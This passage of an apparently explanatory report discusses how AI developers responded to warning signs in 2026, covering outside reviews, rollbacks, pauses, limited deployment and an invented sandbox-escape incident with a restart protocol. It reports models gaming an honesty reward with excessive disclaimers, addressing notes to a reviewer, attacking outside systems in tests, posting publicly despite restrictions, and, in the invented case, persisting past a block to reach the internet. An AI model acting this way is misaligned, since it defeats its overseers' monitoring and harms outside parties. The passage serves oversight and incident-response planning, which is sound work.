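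Better access for reviewers doesn't always mean that the public sees more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list much of what was missing. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks later, too late for it to serve as an early warning.

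*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the strongest, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a run. Still, the article's conclusion goes too far. Outside researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and METR publicly criticised the methods behind Anthropic's rating even while agreeing with the rating.

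### Restricting, rolling back and pausing

A developer that sees a warning sign has several options short of abandoning the model:

| Response | Example from 2026 | What it helps with | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Misuse by the public | Internal work and partners' tests |
| Rollback | Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training | Bad habits noticed soon after they appear | Harm the model has already done |
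| Paused runs | OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks | Repairs to shared systems | Work that the pause doesn't cover |
| Limited redeployment | OpenAI restored access to its long-running model for some staff | Learning how repaired safeguards work in practice | Behaviour too rare to appear in a small trial |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders time to repair flaws but did much less for containment, because a restricted model still runs inside the company and at its partners, sometimes without its usual safeguards. Mythos 5 was running without its safeguards against hacking when it attacked outside systems in tests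 by Anthropic and AISI.

A rollback loses the least training time when the developer notices a problem early. In February, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training, losing three days. A developer that noticed the same habits after two months of training would lose two months, and would be much more tempted to leave them in place.

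In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Forlini reports that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and that other research and product work continued. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems and expand monitoring. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face.

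On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. Using such evidence to decide when to end a pause is better than choosing a date in advance, because two weeks, for example, may be too short for the repairs or longer than necessary.

Companies can also change their own rules about when to stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic's policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company needed flexibility, and lists delaying Mythos among the costly steps it has taken for safety. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule. But a written commitment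 puts an engineer who wants to stop an expensive run in a much stronger position than a precedent does.

### Learning through deployment

OpenAI argues that safety testing must include limited use, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. Limited, monitored use of its long-running model revealed failures that OpenAI then turned into tests. Nobody could have written those tests without first seeing the behaviour. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) included monitoring during training and deployment among its main methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

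Safety engineers want assurance before a system is used, just as an airline needs to know that a plane's wings are strong enough before it carries even a few passengers. Feakins and colleagues would therefore start a safety case during design.

Small trials, like small tests, can miss rare behaviour. A trial of 500 runs has about a 39% chance of revealing something that a model does once in 1,000 runs. A larger trial is more informative but also more likely to cause harm while it runs.

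The word "limited" can also be misleading. OpenAI restricted who could use its long-running model, but the model still found a way to post on a public website. For containment, what the model can reach matters more than how many employees can use it.

OpenAI's argument is strongest when a failure is easy to notice and reverse, such as when a model deletes a test file that staff have backed up. It is much weaker for a model that can break into other companies, because the people harmed never agreed to take part in the trial. Before anyone uses such a model, even internally, the developer should have evidence that the sandbox holds and that staff can stop the model. OpenAI decided in August to hold back its largest run until it had more evidence, which was closer to the safety engineers' position than to its own July article.

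### A worked decision

In this invented case, a developer is testing a new model on 400 coding tasks at once. The sandboxes can reach one internal server, which holds test data. The register states that no machine has a route to the internet and lists any connection to an outside address as a warning sign. At 02:10 one night, a network monitor records such a connection.

| Time | What happens | Who acts |
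|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The system freezes the run, saves its records and pages the on-call staff | Automatic |
| 02:15 | Staff check whether the alert is false; the evaluation's owner is informed but can't cancel it | On-call security, safety and research staff |
| 02:40 | They can't prove that it is false, so they pause all 400 runs and every other job that can reach the server | On-call security engineer |
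| 03:00 | They start searching older records for similar connections and try to identify the outside system | Incident lead from another team |
| 09:00 | They tell the company's leaders, and warn the outside system's owner | Incident lead |

If the pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and could prevent a $10 million incident, pausing is worth it whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. The on-call engineer doesn't need to think a breach is likely.

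By the afternoon, the team knows that a software update two days earlier gave the data server a route to the internet. The model's first request was blocked, but the model kept trying and found the new route. The search also finds that 11 earlier runs from two other evaluations used the route. The incident lead pauses those evaluations as well.

Closing the route isn't enough for a restart, as OpenAI's experience in July showed. The developer in this example requires the following evidence:

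- The engineers can reproduce the escape on a copy of the old system, and the same attempt fails on the repaired one.
- A team that did not make the repair tells several cooperating copies of the new model to escape, with the full token budget and inside a second sandbox that has no internet connection. They fail. They do find an easy route that the team has planted in a separate copy, so the test can detect an escape.
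- The monitor flags a replay of the original run within 30 minutes, both with and without the model's written reasoning.
- Staff have finished searching the older records and told everyone affected.
- In a rehearsal, the on-call engineer stops all 400 runs within five minutes.

The head of security approves the restart instead of the evaluation's owner, who has a deadline. An engineer watches the first 40 runs, and any outside connection stops them all. If the second team's models escape, the developer removes the shared server and copies the test data into each sandbox. The developer also drops any tasks that can't work that way, even if this leaves the evaluation incomplete.
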